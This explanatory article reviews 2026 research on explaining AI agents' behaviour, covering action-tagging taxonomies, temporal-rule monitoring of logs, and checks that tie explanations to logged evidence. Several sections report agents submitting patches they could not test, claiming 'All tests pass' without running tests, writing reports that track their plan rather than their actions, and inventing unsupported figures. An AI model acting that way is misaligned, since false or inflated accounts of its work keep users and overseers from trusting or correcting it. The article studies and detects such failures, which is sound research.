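*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explaining a predictor from explaining an agent. A predictor turns an input x into an output y = f(x), so an explanation can show which parts of x mattered. An agent produces a sequence of states, actions and observations, and it can fail because of how its steps combine, even if each one looks reasonable.

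They first tested attribution methods such as SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features, on programs that sort job adverts into IT and non-IT. The rankings of important words stayed fairly stable when the inputs changed slightly, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for a simple model and 0.61 for a neural network.

The agent experiments used 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web tasks. GPT-5 read each log without seeing the outcome and flagged six kinds of problem, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state of the task. In the airline tasks, it flagged problems with state tracking in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others.

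The samples are small. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper's results table lists 28 successes. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time for any one flag, and more often for at least one of the six flags. In the web tasks, the flag for tool choice appeared only in failed runs, but just two runs succeeded.

Chaduvula and colleagues then trained a simple model to predict success in the airline tasks from the six flags and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked the kinds of problem by their influence on the predictions, but it could not show where a particular run went wrong because the model's input was six yes-or-no values per run, with no information about steps. The flags don't identify the step either, since each covers a whole run. Chaduvula and colleagues propose packaging explanations with the relevant log entries, which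 would help a reader find the step behind a flag.

### Tagging each turn

In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) offer a shared set of labels called Act-ONOMY. It has 10 broad actions, such as planning, reasoning and executing, divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 narrower "leaf" categories. They developed it from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers.

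A language model applies the labels. It splits each turn into what the agent observed, thought and did, picks out passages that show a behaviour, and tags each passage at all three levels. It records the quotation that supports each tag and can consult a library of difficult cases that people have already decided. Finally, it groups the turns into phases and summarises each one.

The table shows how well taggers agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

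| Level | Categories | Two people, 90 quotations | Three models, 523 quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 10 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Sub-action | 46 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Leaf | 120 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

The two columns use different samples, so they are only roughly comparable. The models' scores leave out any passage that only one or two models picked out. At the leaf level, the models agreed with each other much more than the people did, but this doesn't show that their tags were right. On 36 quotations that a person had also tagged, each model chose the person's leaf category only 31% to 36% of the time. The broad actions seem reliable enough for comparing runs, but anyone relying on a leaf tag should read the quotation.

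### Two repair runs, summarised and tagged

Gao and colleagues compare two runs of SWE-agent, which tries to fix bugs in software projects.

| | Bug fixed | Bug not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 10 | 16 |
| Tags | 33 | 53 |
| Reasoning tags | 9 | 22 |
| Executing tags | 9 | 14 |
| Phases in the summary | locate the bug, patch it, verify the fix, submit | search, dead end, second dead end, find the correct file, then patch, recover and submit |

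The summary of the failed run makes its overall course clear, including the two dead ends, which a reader would struggle to see in a list of 53 tags. But "patch, recover and submit" leaves out the most important part of the ending. Four tags in the last turn show that the agent concluded its changes had been applied, planned to test them, recognised that it couldn't run the necessary server, and submitted anyway.

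To see whether this was common, the researchers tagged 32 runs, half of them successful, producing 2,289 tags. The agent recognised such a limit and then submitted in 4 of the 16 failed runs and 1 of the 16 successful ones. A difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about a third of the time.

The timing of reflection, in which the agent examines its own work, gave a clearer result. Over whole runs, reflection made up about the same share of tags in successful and failed runs (9.8% and 9.1%). In the last three turns, it made up 2.8% in successful runs and 9.5% in failed ones. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is 1.2 to 12.2 percentage points. A profile that only counted tags over each whole run would not show this late difference.

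### An invented log with two rules

Researchers already write temporal rules for such agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that forbids access to data before the agent has authenticated itself. The hypothetical log below shows how rule statuses would apply to a coding agent.

| Step | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the user asks for a fix to a date bug | request |
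| 1 | the agent opens the date parser | read |
| 2 | the agent edits the parser | edit |
| 3 | the agent runs the tests, and two fail | test |
| 4 | the agent edits the parser again | edit |
| 5 | the agent searches the test files for "date" | search |
| 6 | the agent submits the patch | submit |
| 7 | the agent writes "Fixed. All tests pass." | report |

The two rules are:

- **Rule A:** G(edit → (¬submit W test)), "after any edit, don't submit until you have run the tests".
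- **Rule B:** G(request → F report), "after any request, report back at some point".

Rule A has the same form as the yard robot's rule about mud, with the edit as the mud, the test as the mat and the submission as the door. Rule Status Assessment would give these statuses:

| Rule or part | Starting step | Status at step 3 | Status at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A as a whole | 0 | violated | violated |
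| ¬submit W test, after the first edit | 2 | active and satisfied | inactive |
| ¬submit W test, after the second edit | 4 | not started | violated |
| Rule B as a whole | 0 | active | active |
| F report, after the request | 0 | active | active |

At step 5 the agent still has to run the tests and report to the user. It later reports but never tests its final version. A runtime monitor, however, would treat the duty to test as open until the agent submits at step 6.

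A summary could accurately list the agent's actions as editing the parser, running the tests, revising its fix and submitting it, but a reader would probably not realise that the tests came before the last edit. The global trigger heuristic would also fail to detect the problem and would mark the task as done at step 3.

The result depends on the label at step 5. If a tagger labelled that step "test" because it involves test files, Rule A would hold. Broad categories don't help, because they can combine different actions. Of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's six action types, "execute" covers both running tests and searching test files from the command line. It is safer to take labels from the exact command where possible and use a model only for labels that depend on meaning, such as "plans a test".

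### Reports that don't match the log

Real agents also make claims like the false one at step 7. In one of the coding sessions, an agent reported "All tests pass" when the only commands in the relevant part of its log were text searches of test files. On average, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could match the claims in an agent's final report to only about 9% of its actions. This figure is less worrying than the unsupported claims, because a short report has to leave out most of a long run.

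They also compared the order of actions in each report with the agent's earlier plan and with its log. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log. A developer who reads only the report could therefore miss the departures that need explaining.

Such mismatches don't show that the agent meant to deceive. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a report as unfaithful if it overstates what the run achieved, whatever the reason.

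Using another model to check the claims is risky too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's model accepted 67% of 99 sampled claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%.

### A language model explaining a rover's route

A language model can also explain a different kind of agent, as in the earlier work that turned decision-tree paths into English. In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for scientists planning a rover mission. Although the rover's speed is uncertain, a search-based planner simulates many possible journeys and chooses a route past three drilling sites within 24 hours.

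The assistant can look up mission documents and run the planner again under new conditions. For example, the original route takes 20.15 hours, while forcing a different order of sites gives a route of 24.45 hours, which is over the limit. The assistant's instructions forbid technical terms from the search, such as "value estimates", and require every claim to come from a tool's output or the user's question. Its answers therefore explain what a route means for the mission more than how the search found it.

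The researchers tested four versions on 115 questions. The table shows the faithfulness scores, which measure whether the planner's data and the tools' outputs support the claims in an answer.

| Version, using GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| question only | 26.7% |
| instructions, but no tools or documents | 56.1% |
| instructions and tools | 72.6% |
| instructions, tools and documents | 90.9% |

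Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged these answers and agreed with the researchers on 87.8% of a hand-labelled sample of 50, so the large improvement is probably real. When the two models swapped roles, the full assistant scored 65.3%, but GPT-5.4, as the judge, agreed with the researchers only half the time, so that score is weak evidence.

The full assistant made all the expected tool calls with the right settings for only 46.8% of questions. Ho and colleagues point out that it can sometimes reach the right answer another way. But an answer can be faithful to the planner's output and still describe the wrong scenario.

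Some errors were hard to spot. When asked how much time the plan left to spare, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 3.85 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 added that the third drilling segment contributed 1.4 hours of this, a figure no tool had produced. The assistant also gave inconsistent answers about how the planner works. When asked in different ways how the planner weighs ice against uncertainty, it sometimes gave the right formula and sometimes wrongly said that uncertainty was only a tiebreaker.

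The study didn't test whether the answers helped scientists to understand or choose routes.

### Tying each claim to a logged event

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, make a program check the evidence before a language model writes the explanation. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the user's goal into separate requirements.
2. At each step, have a language model propose which requirements the agent treats as met and which ones the log supports, with a pointer to the log entry behind each proposal.
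3. Reject any proposal whose pointer is missing or leads to the wrong kind of entry.
4. Flag any requirement that the agent treats as met without evidence, or ignores despite evidence.
5. Write an explanation of each step and a summary of the run, using only the checked record.

The local and global explanations therefore use the same evidence. On a sample of 32 logs from question-answering agents, the checked records matched 82% of the entries in a person's analysis, compared with 6% when a model filled in the same form in one go. Any mistake in an entry made it count as wrong. Human raters preferred the resulting explanations to those from a directly prompted model in 80 of 104 comparisons, and preferred the prompted model's explanations in one.

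A pointer to a step in the log does not by itself show that a claim is true. In the invented log, "All tests pass" could point to the test run at step 3, but two tests failed there and the agent edited the code afterwards. The check therefore has to cover the test results and the order of events, as well as whether the agent ran the tests. Vineis and colleagues include an optional check that the cited text supports the claim.

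*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a simpler check that needs no model. Every name, file path and number in the final answer must appear in some tool's output. This can catch an agent that answers from memory. With an ordinary prompt, about half of one large model's answers to questions about software projects were correct but failed the check. But a refusal passes because it contains nothing to check, which is another case of vacuous truth. When Elkoussy and Perez told the agents to use only retrieved evidence, most of the larger models' improvement came from refusals.

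### When the log can't settle the reason

An explanation can match every logged event and still give the wrong reason for an action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases where an agent tried to walk into a wall. When the researchers separately asked the model about the same situation, it correctly answered each time that the way was blocked. These answers don't show that the agent "knew" about the wall and ignored it, because the model may have drawn on information that it didn't use when it chose the move.

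Comparing an agent's stated reasons with its actions can reveal contradictions, but *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for the stated reasoning to be the cause. Finding the cause requires an intervention. Suppose the invented agent had written at step 5 that it was skipping the tests because they were slow. Someone could restart it from that point many times, with slow tests in some runs and fast ones in others, and see whether their speed changes how often the agent runs them.
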